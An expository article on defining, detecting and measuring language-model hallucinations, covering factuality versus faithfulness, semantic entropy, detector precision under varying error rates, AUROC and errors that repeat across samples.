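# Hallucination detection and hallucination measurement: what operational signals can and cannot establish

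## What counts as a hallucination

Language models, which underlie chatbots, search assistants and summarizing tools, write text by predicting, piece by piece, how it is likely to continue. A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or that is not supported by the source the model should have relied on. Hallucinations usually read as smoothly as correct statements, so style rarely reveals them. People who run these models therefore look for other signs, such as whether the answer changes when the question is asked again, how much probability the model assigned to its own words, and whether the answer matches a document. These are proxy signals, which can be measured without knowing the truth and tend to accompany errors. How much a signal reveals depends first on what counts as an error, and researchers have defined that in several ways.

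The word "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it had a favourable sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work on sharpening images and filling in their missing parts. In language research, it first meant a machine translation unrelated to the original text, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Summarization researchers widened it to any content that the source document does not support. As models began to answer questions without a document, it came to cover factual errors too. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives a definition typical of current usage, fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". This definition combines a test of accuracy with a test of support, and the two can give opposite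 results.

### How a model comes to different answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling routine draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text, and the cycle starts again with that token in view. For a token with score z_i, the probability is

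p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Low temperatures favour the leading token and high ones spread the chances. In Hydari and Iqbal's worked example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The leader's probability is about 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5, 64 percent at 1 and 45 percent at 2. If the four tokens stood for four possible starting times of a meeting, more than one run in three at temperature 1 would produce a time other than the favourite. No step of the procedure compares the time with a calendar.

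At a temperature of zero, the routine takes the highest-scoring token. This removes the deliberate randomness but does not guarantee identical answers. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change how the hardware groups and rounds its sums, which shifts the scores slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can swap them, and the rest of the answer can then diverge. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) calls this variation unintentional, to distinguish it from the intentional variation that sampling produces. It adds that a provider is likely to send successive requests to different processors, which also causes unintentional variation.

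### Truth and support

Suppose a company memo from March lists the weekly team meeting for Tuesday at 10:00. In April the team moved the meeting to 11:00, still on Tuesday, and nobody corrected the memo. An AI assistant receives the memo and an employee's question about the meeting.

A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check separately, so "on Tuesday at 10:00" contains two claims. A claim is factually correct if it matches how the world is. It is faithful, or grounded, if a given source supports it, whether or not the source is right. For the starting time, 11:00 is factually correct, while 10:00 is faithful to the source. A claim can be both correct and faithful, only correct, only faithful, or neither.

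| Case | Claim in the answer | Kind of hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | The meeting is on Tuesday. | None |
| Supported but false | It starts at 10:00. | Factual error only |
| Unsupported but true | It starts at 11:00. | Faithfulness error only |
| Unsupported and false | It starts at 9:00. | Both |

A program that compares answers with the memo would pass 10:00 and flag 11:00. That is the right result for an employee who asked for a summary of the memo, but an employee who wants to attend the meeting needs the opposite.

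Many papers describe variants of this case. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, draw the same four quadrants, using a source document that gives the wrong title for the album *1989*. Bao, Li and colleagues' *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of summaries, defines hallucination to include the answer "water is odorless" if the passage states that water has a smell. Ji and colleagues, however, point to work that treats factuality and faithfulness as the same thing by taking the source as the standard of fact. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the usual division treats any true output as faithful, even one that contradicts its input, such as an answer that Google dates from 1998 when the supplied text gives 2001. This objection applies to loose usage but not to the definitions that Ji and colleagues adopt, under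 which the 1998 answer is true but unfaithful.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of how often unsupported claims turn out to be true in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They took 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries from four systems and one by a journalist, and asked trained annotators to mark every span of words that the article did not support. More than 70 percent of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these added information from outside the article, and over 90 percent of those additions were wrong. In one correct addition, a model outside those four gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, although the article never mentioned the year. These systems were far weaker than today's, so the percentages do not apply to current systems. The models pretrained on large text collections had the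 highest share of true additions, which suggests that unsupported but true claims are more common now.

Researchers disagree about whether such additions are faults. Maynez and colleagues accept them in a summary if they are true, and note that the field has no consensus. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) applies the word "hallucinated" to any name or other entity that a reader could not infer from the document, then sorts these entities into factual and non-factual ones.

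Liu and colleagues propose to settle such disputes by having evaluators declare in advance a reference world (the facts that count), the part of it available to the model, and a conflict policy (a rule for which source wins when two disagree). The 11:00 answer is a hallucination if the policy makes the memo the authority, and the 10:00 answer is one if the current calendar overrides the memo. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address in Baker Street, and the reply to a question about where he lives is that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might well call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering would not. The proposal doesn't determine which policy is right for a given use, but it shows that many disagreements over whether an answer is a hallucination are disagreements over the policy.

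### When the evidence does not settle the matter

Now the assistant adds that the meeting lasts an hour. The memo doesn't mention the meeting's length, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how test sets for hallucination detection differ, uses three verdicts to allow for such cases: supported, contradicted or undetermined, always relative to the evidence at hand. In the table above, "unsupported" covers both contradicted and undetermined claims.

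Definitions differ on whether a claim counts as a hallucination when the declared standard can't settle whether it is true. Liu and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false under that standard, so an unknown claim doesn't qualify. Maynez and colleagues count anything that the document does not support. If the document doesn't give a meeting's length, claiming that it lasted an hour is a hallucination under the second definition but not the first. Test sets differ in a similar way. According to Belikova and Rykov's survey, FActScore labels each claim only as supported or unsupported, so an invented meeting length and a wrong starting time get the same label. ANAH separates contradictory statements from unverifiable ones and from sentences with no checkable fact.

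An older pair of terms covers similar ground. In Ji and colleagues' survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source (9:00 where the memo has 10:00), and an extrinsic hallucination is one that the source can neither confirm nor refute (the hour's length). An extrinsic hallucination may be true. The terms look tidy, but their meaning has drifted:

- Maynez and colleagues drew the line by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses terms from the document, and an extrinsic one brings in terms from outside. They class "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty, although in their reading it merely fails to confirm that he had held the office.
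- Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call an output extrinsic if neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify it. If the length of the meeting is in the company calendar, that claim drops out of the category.
- Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. *The Map of Misbelief* has a similar definition.

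Under the training-data definition, an answer can be false without being a hallucination. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked after the Paris games about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo. They do not count this as a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. By the same reasoning, an assistant that had absorbed the March memo in training and answered 10:00 from memory would be wrong without hallucinating. They argue that invention and outdated facts need separate measurement because they have different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it lacks knowledge reduces invention but adds no facts, while giving it fresh documents addresses outdated facts. However, it is hard to check whether an answer agrees with the training data. Bang and colleagues concede that the relevant text could be anywhere in the data,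 and for two of their three tests they assume that Wikipedia is included.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Another way to sort wrong answers is to ask the question repeatedly and see whether the answer changes. Suppose someone asks the assistant for the starting time fifteen times, without giving it the memo. If the answers are 9:00, 10:30, 2:00 and so on, the error is arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the sampling routine. If the answer is 10:00 every time, the error is self-consistent.

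In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focus on arbitrary hallucinations. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib (the protein variant KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). They distinguish these hallucinations from errors with other causes, such as misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, so it can detect arbitrary errors but not an error that all the answers share.

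*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of errors that repeat, which it calls self-consistent. The method takes the model's answer at temperature zero and fifteen more at a temperature of 0.5, then uses a language-inference program to test whether the answers entail each other. If all sixteen mean the same thing and the answer is wrong, the error is self-consistent. If even one sample differs, the error is classed as inconsistent. This rule is strict, since a wrong answer with a 95 percent chance on each independent draw would appear in all fifteen samples only about 46 percent of the time (0.95 to the fifteenth power). The boundary between the classes therefore depends on the number of samples and the temperature, and an error close to it can fall on either side.

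Different papers define "confabulation" differently. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary wrong answers. Kim, Gal and colleagues, in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), use it for wrong answers that persist through every rewording of the question, variant of the instructions and sampling setting they try. If any of those variations produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The example below shows how the labels apply when the true time is 11:00 and the first answer is wrong.

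| Answers on repeated asking | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes 10:00, sometimes 11:00 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| 10:00 under every variation | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| 9:00, 10:30, 2:00, never 11:00 | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The two senses conflict on the cases that matter most, though they overlap when a model's answers vary but are all wrong. The terms "arbitrary" and "self-consistent" avoid this conflict. Tan and colleagues' self-consistency also differs from Kim and colleagues' confabulation, because Tan and colleagues keep the wording of the question fixed. An error can recur across fifteen samples of the same question but disappear when someone rephrases it.

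### A property of more than the model

Kim and colleagues also reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated without any sign of doubt. They put "I don't know" and "I am not sure, but maybe 10:00" in a separate class, expressed uncertainty. They labelled the questions that two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, failed to answer correctly. When the instructions asked only for an answer, they labelled 36 percent of these as confabulations and 2 percent as expressed uncertainty. When they left the models' weights unchanged but added an instruction inviting the models to admit ignorance, confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 percent. Semantic illusions changed little, from 62 to 64 percent.

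Results like this support the position in Belikova and Rykov's *Mycelium* that hallucination is a property of the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit of evaluation together, so the model alone does not determine whether an output is a hallucination. In the meeting example, the assistant wrote, "The meeting is on Tuesday and starts at 10:00." The memo supports both claims, but according to the current calendar, the starting time is wrong. The same sentence would have been true in March, which is why Belikova and Rykov attach a date to world knowledge. The input determines which evidence is relevant. The memo is the relevant evidence for a request to summarize it, while the calendar is relevant to a question about when to turn up.

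Changing the unit of evaluation can change the result even when everything else stays the same. An annotator who checks the sentence against the calendar as a whole response counts one hallucination out of one, while an annotator who checks each claim counts one out of two. An annotator who marks spans might highlight only "10:00" or the whole clause around it. Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from two test sets are directly comparable only if the sets agree closely enough on choices like these, and they include this condition in a formula for detector scores.

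Some models plainly invent more than others, and the relational definition is consistent with that. If two models receive the same memos and questions, and one evaluator checks both sets of answers claim by claim against the same calendar, a difference in the results comes from the models. Bang and colleagues go further and hold that the standard can be internal to the model, consisting of its training data and input. Even then, someone has chosen a body of evidence, and two models with different training data would face different standards, so the same answer of 10:00 could be a hallucination from one and not from the other.

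## Finding errors, counting errors and proving claims true

If the company makes its current calendar the standard for answers about meetings, it can ask three questions that people often confuse: whether a particular answer from its assistant is suspect (detection), how often the assistant is wrong (measurement), and whether a particular claim is true (verification).

Detection needs a signal that tends to be stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) treats detection as a yes-or-no classification. Each answer gets a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the answer if the score is below a chosen threshold. The ground truth is a separate quantity that comes from grading the answer. A detector in live use has no access to the grade, so a flag is a guess about what a grader would find.

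An evaluator can measure how often a model is wrong without finding every wrong answer. This takes a representative sample of the answers of interest, with labels that are correct or whose errors the evaluator can estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a measurement of this kind. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for factual errors in the replies. People who independently checked claims extracted from the replies agreed with this grader 75 percent of the time. The report's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8 percent of its responses had at least one major error, compared with 12.7 and 22.0 percent for the older model o3.

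OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the model on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and warns that error rates on these cases should be much higher than in production. Such a test can show that a new model repeats fewer known errors than an old one, but it can't show how often either model errs in ordinary use.

Verifying a claim requires evidence that bears on that claim, such as a calendar entry or, for some mathematical claims, a formal proof. The assistant's usual accuracy and its confidence are not such evidence. The evidence can also be wrong. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, point out that the knowledge bases used for checking have no rigorous guarantee and are too large for people to scrutinize, and that a language model used as a verifier may also hallucinate.

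Yang and colleagues' survey describes a single process for detecting and measuring hallucinations: split the response into parts, extract the facts, score each fact and add up the scores. An operator who could do this without error for every answer would find the errors, count them and prove the other claims true all at once. Nobody can, so the three tasks are separate in practice. Bouchard and Chauhan note that deployed systems often produce far too many answers for people to check them all, so operators verify a few claims, estimate an error rate from a sample and rely on signals for the rest.

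Monitoring is a fourth activity, in which an operator tracks a signal over time, such as the daily share of flagged answers. A change in the signal may come from the model, users' questions or the detector. The operator needs measurement to learn whether errors have become more common, and verification to learn whether a particular claim is false. Monitoring methods are still unsettled, and the US standards agency NIST (2026), drawing on three workshops and a literature review, reports repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

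### A detector and 10,000 answers

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong, so the prevalence of errors is 5 percent. A detector checks every answer. Its sensitivity, the share of wrong answers it flags, is 80 percent. Its specificity, the share of right answers it leaves unflagged, is 90 percent. It flags 400 of the 500 wrong answers and 950 of the 9,500 right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
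|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, in this case 400 out of 1,350, or about 30 percent. For prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c, the general formula is

precision = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p))

The sensitivity of 80 percent is the share of wrong answers that get flagged, but it is easy to mistake for the chance that a flagged answer is wrong. Doctors and patients make the same mistake with medical tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) opens with the example of a common blood test that is positive for about 86 percent of men with prostate cancer. A positive result doesn't make cancer almost certain, because the 86 percent describes only men who have the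 disease, and the result may also come from one of the many men who don't.

The detector is still useful for directing review. Someone who reads the 1,350 flagged answers finds 400 errors, while finding that many by reading answers at random would take about 8,000 answers. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend targeted review for this reason. A random sample is better for counting errors. If it had 1,350 answers, it would contain about 68 errors, which gives the correct error rate of 5 percent, whereas the flagged answers alone would give 30 percent.

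The number of flags is also a poor count of errors. The flag rate is 13.5 percent, nearly three times the true error rate. Other detectors undercount errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector with the consensus of human annotators on 50 samples of financial text. The component that checks whether the input supports the size of a figure had a precision of 95.1 percent but missed 46.6 percent of the errors. At those rates, it would raise only about 56 flags for every 100 errors. An operator who knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity on the answers in question can correct the flag rate to estimate the error rate.

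The flag rate can match the error rate by accident. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, the two are equal when exactly a third of the answers are wrong. Out of 10,000 answers, the detector would then miss about 667 wrong ones and flag about 667 correct ones. These mistakes cancel in the total, so the error count would be right even though about 1,330 answers were mislabeled.

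A flag raises the chance that a single answer is wrong from 5 percent to about 30 percent, so a flagged answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. If an answer is not flagged, the chance falls to about 1.2 percent, because 100 of the 8,650 unflagged answers are wrong, and the detector's output does not show which ones.

These figures are also averages over different kinds of error. Suppose 400 of the 500 errors are arbitrary and 100 are self-consistent, and the detector works by comparing repeated answers. It might catch all of the arbitrary errors and none of the self-consistent ones. Its overall sensitivity would then be 80 percent, but its sensitivity would be zero for an employee whose wrong answer never varies. The mix of errors can differ a great deal between models. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) sorts hallucinations into two types, Ghost and Flickering, which differ in how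 easily detectors find them. On 347 questions where the models LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated, 248 of LLaDA's errors were Ghost errors, compared with 84 of Dream's. The exact shares depend on how one judges whether two answers are equivalent. Even so, a sensitivity measured on one model may not hold for another.

### The effect of prevalence

Now suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong and the detector stays the same.

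| | 5 percent wrong | 1 percent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Right answers flagged | 950 | 990 |
| Precision | 30% | 7.5% |
| Flag rate | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.2% |

About 12 of every 13 flags now fall on correct answers, so a detector loses precision as the model it monitors makes fewer errors. At the response-level error rates OpenAI reported, a detector with this sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of about 69 percent on o3's replies and 29 percent on gpt-5-thinking's.

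That calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed while prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes, but notes that differences between populations can shift them. The assumption is probably weaker for language models, because a new model may make different kinds of errors and users may ask it different questions.

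The example also shows why monitoring isn't enough on its own. An operator who saw only the daily flag rate could not tell a much better model from an unchanged one. Errors have fallen by four-fifths, but the flag rate has dropped only from 13.5 to 10.7 percent. If errors had stayed at 5 percent and specificity had risen from 90 to 93 percent, perhaps because users had started asking simpler questions, the detector would have flagged 1,065 answers, almost the same as the 1,070 it flags now.

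OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) illustrates the problem of rare errors. To forecast the model's behaviour in use, OpenAI sampled past conversations uniformly, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each and labelled the results automatically. This design suits measurement because the sample is close to ordinary traffic. But OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours. It does not treat an increase in fabricated facts as a high risk, because the overall rate was very low and the automated judge was less precise for that category.

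### Good ranking with poor precision

Sensitivity, specificity and precision all depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more errors but also flags more right answers. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots sensitivity against the share of right answers flagged, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one.

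A list of five answers is enough to compute it:

| Suspicion score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Wrong |
| 0.7 | Right |
| 0.6 | Wrong |
| 0.3 | Right |
| 0.1 | Right |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right answers, and the one at 0.6 outranks two. The detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An operator has to flag the top three answers to catch both errors, which gives a precision of two-thirds.

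If each right answer is replaced with twenty that have the same score, the detector orders 100 of the 120 pairs correctly, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But a threshold of 0.6 now flags twenty right answers along with the two errors, and precision falls to 9 percent. The AUROC compares one wrong answer with one right answer at a time, so it does not depend on how many right answers there are.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins, using the internal activations of small models. In the test text from one of these models, SmolLM2, only 2.4 percent of tokens were such starting points. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the activations, reached an AUROC of 0.90. At the threshold they used, however, it found 39 percent of the starting points, and only 32 percent of its flags were right.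 That is still far better than flagging tokens at random, which would be right 2.4 percent of the time.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn of this problem in bioinformatics, where the cases of interest are often rare. They trace it to the intuitive but wrong assumption that high specificity means few false alarms. A detector with 90 percent specificity still flags 10 percent of the error-free cases, and if there are very many of those, the false alarms can outnumber all the errors. They recommend plotting precision against recall (another name for sensitivity).

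The area under the precision-recall curve has the opposite weakness, because it rises and falls with prevalence. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, prefers AUROC for this reason. In its results, the detection method RadFlag had a precision-recall area of 0.73 on answers from the model MedGemma-4B, even though its AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing. The precision-recall area was high because 76.5 percent of those answers were hallucinations, so even random scores would have reached about 0.77.

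AUROC is still often the main figure reported. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 detection methods, uses it as its primary metric. AUROC is reasonable for comparing detectors, but an operator planning a review also needs the prevalence and the precision at a particular threshold. The definition of precision also needs checking. Bouchard and Chauhan count correct answers as the positive class, so precision in their results is the share of answers passing the threshold that are correct.

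A signal that ranks answers poorly can also have fairly high precision. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hedges such as "I think" or "might" reveal errors in the answers of five open-weight models. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, and the AUROC of their wording was only 0.56. Yet 64 percent of the hedged answers were wrong. Precision was that high because roughly 44 percent of all attempted answers were wrong. If 5 percent were wrong and the models hedged at the same rates, only about 10 percent of hedged answers would be wrong.

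### Hard cases

A lucky guess is true even though the model had no good basis for it. Sadi and colleagues produced many likely examples by removing the key detail from factual questions. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, 48 percent of their answers matched the original key. Not all of these matches were luck, because some of the shortened questions still narrowed the possibilities considerably. But only 5.7 percent of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, so readers could rarely identify a guess from its wording.

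If a detector flags a guess that happens to be correct, a test against ground truth counts the flag as a false alarm. An error count leaves the guess out, and verification confirms it. Each result is correct for its own task, but none of them shows whether the model will be right next time. To learn that, an evaluator has to ask many similar questions. An assistant that picks at random among four plausible starting times, one of them correct, will be right about a quarter of the time. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, the assistant averages a quarter of a point by guessing and gets nothing by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such grading is one reason models guess when they are uncertain.

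A detector can also flag an answer that is true and well founded. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "the capital is Canberra" from memory when the evidence it was given doesn't contain this fact. A program that checks the answer against the evidence flags it as unsupported. This flag is correct about faithfulness, and is a false alarm only if someone takes it to mean the answer is untrue. Some flags are wrong by both standards. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, eight of the nine false alarms in the check for implicit claims involved outputs from the base model, whose faithful paraphrases of the input triggered a pattern matcher. In the 10,000-answer example, an operator who blocked every flagged answer without verifying any would lose 950 right answers.

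The most dangerous case is a false answer that passes every check. Suppose a meeting has moved from 10:00 to 11:00, but the assistant has the outdated March memo and answers 10:00. It gives the same answer each time someone asks and assigns it a high probability. The memo supports the answer, and an LLM judge that reads the memo approves it. If these four checks were independent and each missed 20 percent of wrong answers, all four would miss the same error only about once in 600 cases. But the memo shaped the model's answer, its confidence and the judge's verdict, so one outdated document can make all four checks fail together. The current calendar would expose the error, because someone updates it separately from the memo. If nobody had updated the calendar either, the answer would pass that check too.

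## Disagreement between repeated answers

An operator can ask the assistant the same question several times and compare the answers, without needing a calendar, a memo or access to the model's internals. The idea is that a model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. The comparison has to ignore phrasing, since "10:00", "It starts at ten" and "The meeting begins at 10 a.m." all mean the same thing.

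### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps.

1. **Sample.** The model answers the question several times, with only the random seed changing. They used ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. **Cluster.** A language model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too.
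3. **Compute the entropy.** A formula converts the sizes of the clusters into one number, which is zero if all the answers fall into one cluster and grows as they spread out.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a precise answer entails a vaguer one. "Tuesday at 10:00" entails "Tuesday", but not the reverse, so the two go into separate clusters. The sorting program also needs the question as input, since "10:00" alone is not a complete claim. The program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing cluster, and opens a new cluster if none matches. If all ten answers differ, it compares 45 pairs, which takes up to 90 entailment judgments, in addition to the work of generating ten answers instead of one.

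If p_i is the share of cluster i, the semantic entropy is

SE = − Σ_i p_i ln p_i

In the main version, p_i comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the cluster, rescaled so that the p_i add up to one. Some providers hide those probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also offer a discrete version in which p_i is the fraction of answers that fall in the cluster. The discrete version performed about as well.

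Suppose the assistant, without the memo, answers the question about the meeting ten times. Six answers mean 10:00, three mean 11:00 and one means 9:00. The discrete version gives

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers that all differed would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Now suppose the assistant absorbed the March memo in training and answers 10:00 all ten times. There is one cluster with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is zero, the entropy is zero. The meeting is at 11:00, so the lowest possible score belongs to a falsehood.

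The score applies to the question as a whole, so in the first run the three correct answers get the same 0.90 as the seven wrong ones. It would still be 0.90 if the meeting really were at 10:00. Semantic entropy can therefore show that answers to a question are unstable, but it can't identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues needed a single answer to grade in their tests, so they sampled another at a temperature of 0.1 and treated it as the model's best attempt.

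Longer texts are harder to compare directly because two versions can cover different topics without contradicting each other. If a model writes someone's biography twice, the first version may begin with the person's family and the second with their schooling. For biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues used a program to split each text into claims and write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. They calculated the entropy of the answers to each question, including the original claim as an answer, and averaged it over the claim's questions to get the claim's score.

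SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is an earlier, related method. It also samples several responses and checks them for inconsistency, using only the model's text output. Tan and colleagues group it with semantic entropy among methods that assume consistent answers are more likely to be right.

### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets and six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its mean AUROC over these 30 combinations was 0.790. Naive entropy, which is computed from word-sequence probabilities and so counts every phrasing as a different outcome, reached 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698, and a probe gave 0.687.

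These figures come from models that are now several generations old. The researchers also withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few errors to study when they had those passages. The comparison between methods is more likely to still apply than the figures themselves. Grouping answers by meaning added about 0.10 to the AUROC of a method that otherwise used the same kind of information.

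The method targets arbitrary errors, but the grading counted every wrong answer as an error, including errors that repeat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds arbitrary errors. They also state that it "does not guarantee factuality".

### From consistency to correctness

It is tempting to read low entropy as a sign of truth anyway. Written out, the inference needs four premises:

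- The sampled answers show how the model would answer this question in general.
- The clusters separate answers that differ in a way that matters, and only those.
- An answer that keeps coming back has a stable cause and is not a guess.
- That cause leads to the truth.

Ten samples are limited evidence of how the model answers in general. An answer that the model gives nine times in ten will sometimes appear in all ten samples, making the entropy zero. More samples would make this less likely, but they would all still use the same wording of the question and the same instructions.

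Clustering can also fail by separating compatible answers. LLaMA 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year does not entail the day, so the program put the answers in separate clusters and computed a high entropy, even though the answers were compatible and the reference answer was 1998. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the distinction would be right in some contexts. A program that merged conflicting answers, such as 10:00 and 10:30, would hide a real disagreement.

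The premise about a stable cause is better supported. If the answer hardly changes over many draws, something is keeping it stable. The cause may be a well-documented fact, a popular misconception in the training data, a faulty habit of reasoning or an outdated memo in the prompt. All of these produce agreement, and the ten answers don't show which one is responsible, so sampling doesn't support the last premise.

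Agreement between people can be much stronger evidence than agreement between samples from one model. Suppose ten people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If all ten agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)^10, or nearly 5,000 to 1. Ten samples from one model share the same weights and input, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the rest.

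Consistency is still some evidence that an answer is correct. An AUROC of 0.79 means that consistent answers were right more often than inconsistent ones in those tests. This evidence is weaker when more of a model's errors repeat across answers.

### Errors that do not vary

Tan and colleagues measured how repeated errors affect detectors. They used four open models and two question sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). For each of the eight pairings, they built two test sets that contained correct answers and equal numbers of errors. In one set, every error was repeated in all fifteen samples, and in the other, every error was inconsistent. The first two columns of figures give the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, and the last gives the range over all eight pairings.

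| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), the model's rating of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other collection | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same collection | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

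Semantic entropy's AUROC falls from 0.88, near the top of the table, to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. This is partly a result of how the test set was built. An error counts as self-consistent only if its samples agree, which gives it an entropy of zero, the lowest possible score. When the detector compares such an error with a correct answer, it can at best tie, and a tie counts as half. If every error scored zero and a share q of the correct answers did too, the AUROC would be q/2, so 0.46 is about what we would expect if 92 percent of the correct answers were also perfectly consistent. Scores slightly above 0.5 are possible because a new set of samples can contain a stray answer. The way errors were selected also raises the 0.88 score, because every error in that test set has at least one sample that disagrees.

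An ordinary set of errors contains both kinds. If a share w of the wrong answers is self-consistent and the correct answers are the same throughout, the overall AUROC is the weighted average

AUROC = 0.46w + 0.88(1 − w)

The detector's AUROC is 0.80 if a fifth of the errors repeat, 0.67 if half do, and 0.54 if four-fifths do. So its AUROC, like its sensitivity, depends on the mix of errors in the test.

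The results for the other detectors are more informative, because self-consistent errors are not defined by token probabilities, self-ratings or internal activations. These detectors all got worse too. The decline for token probability is unsurprising, since an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability. The probes declined less and stayed well above chance, so the model evidently contains some information about these errors, though less than about errors that vary.

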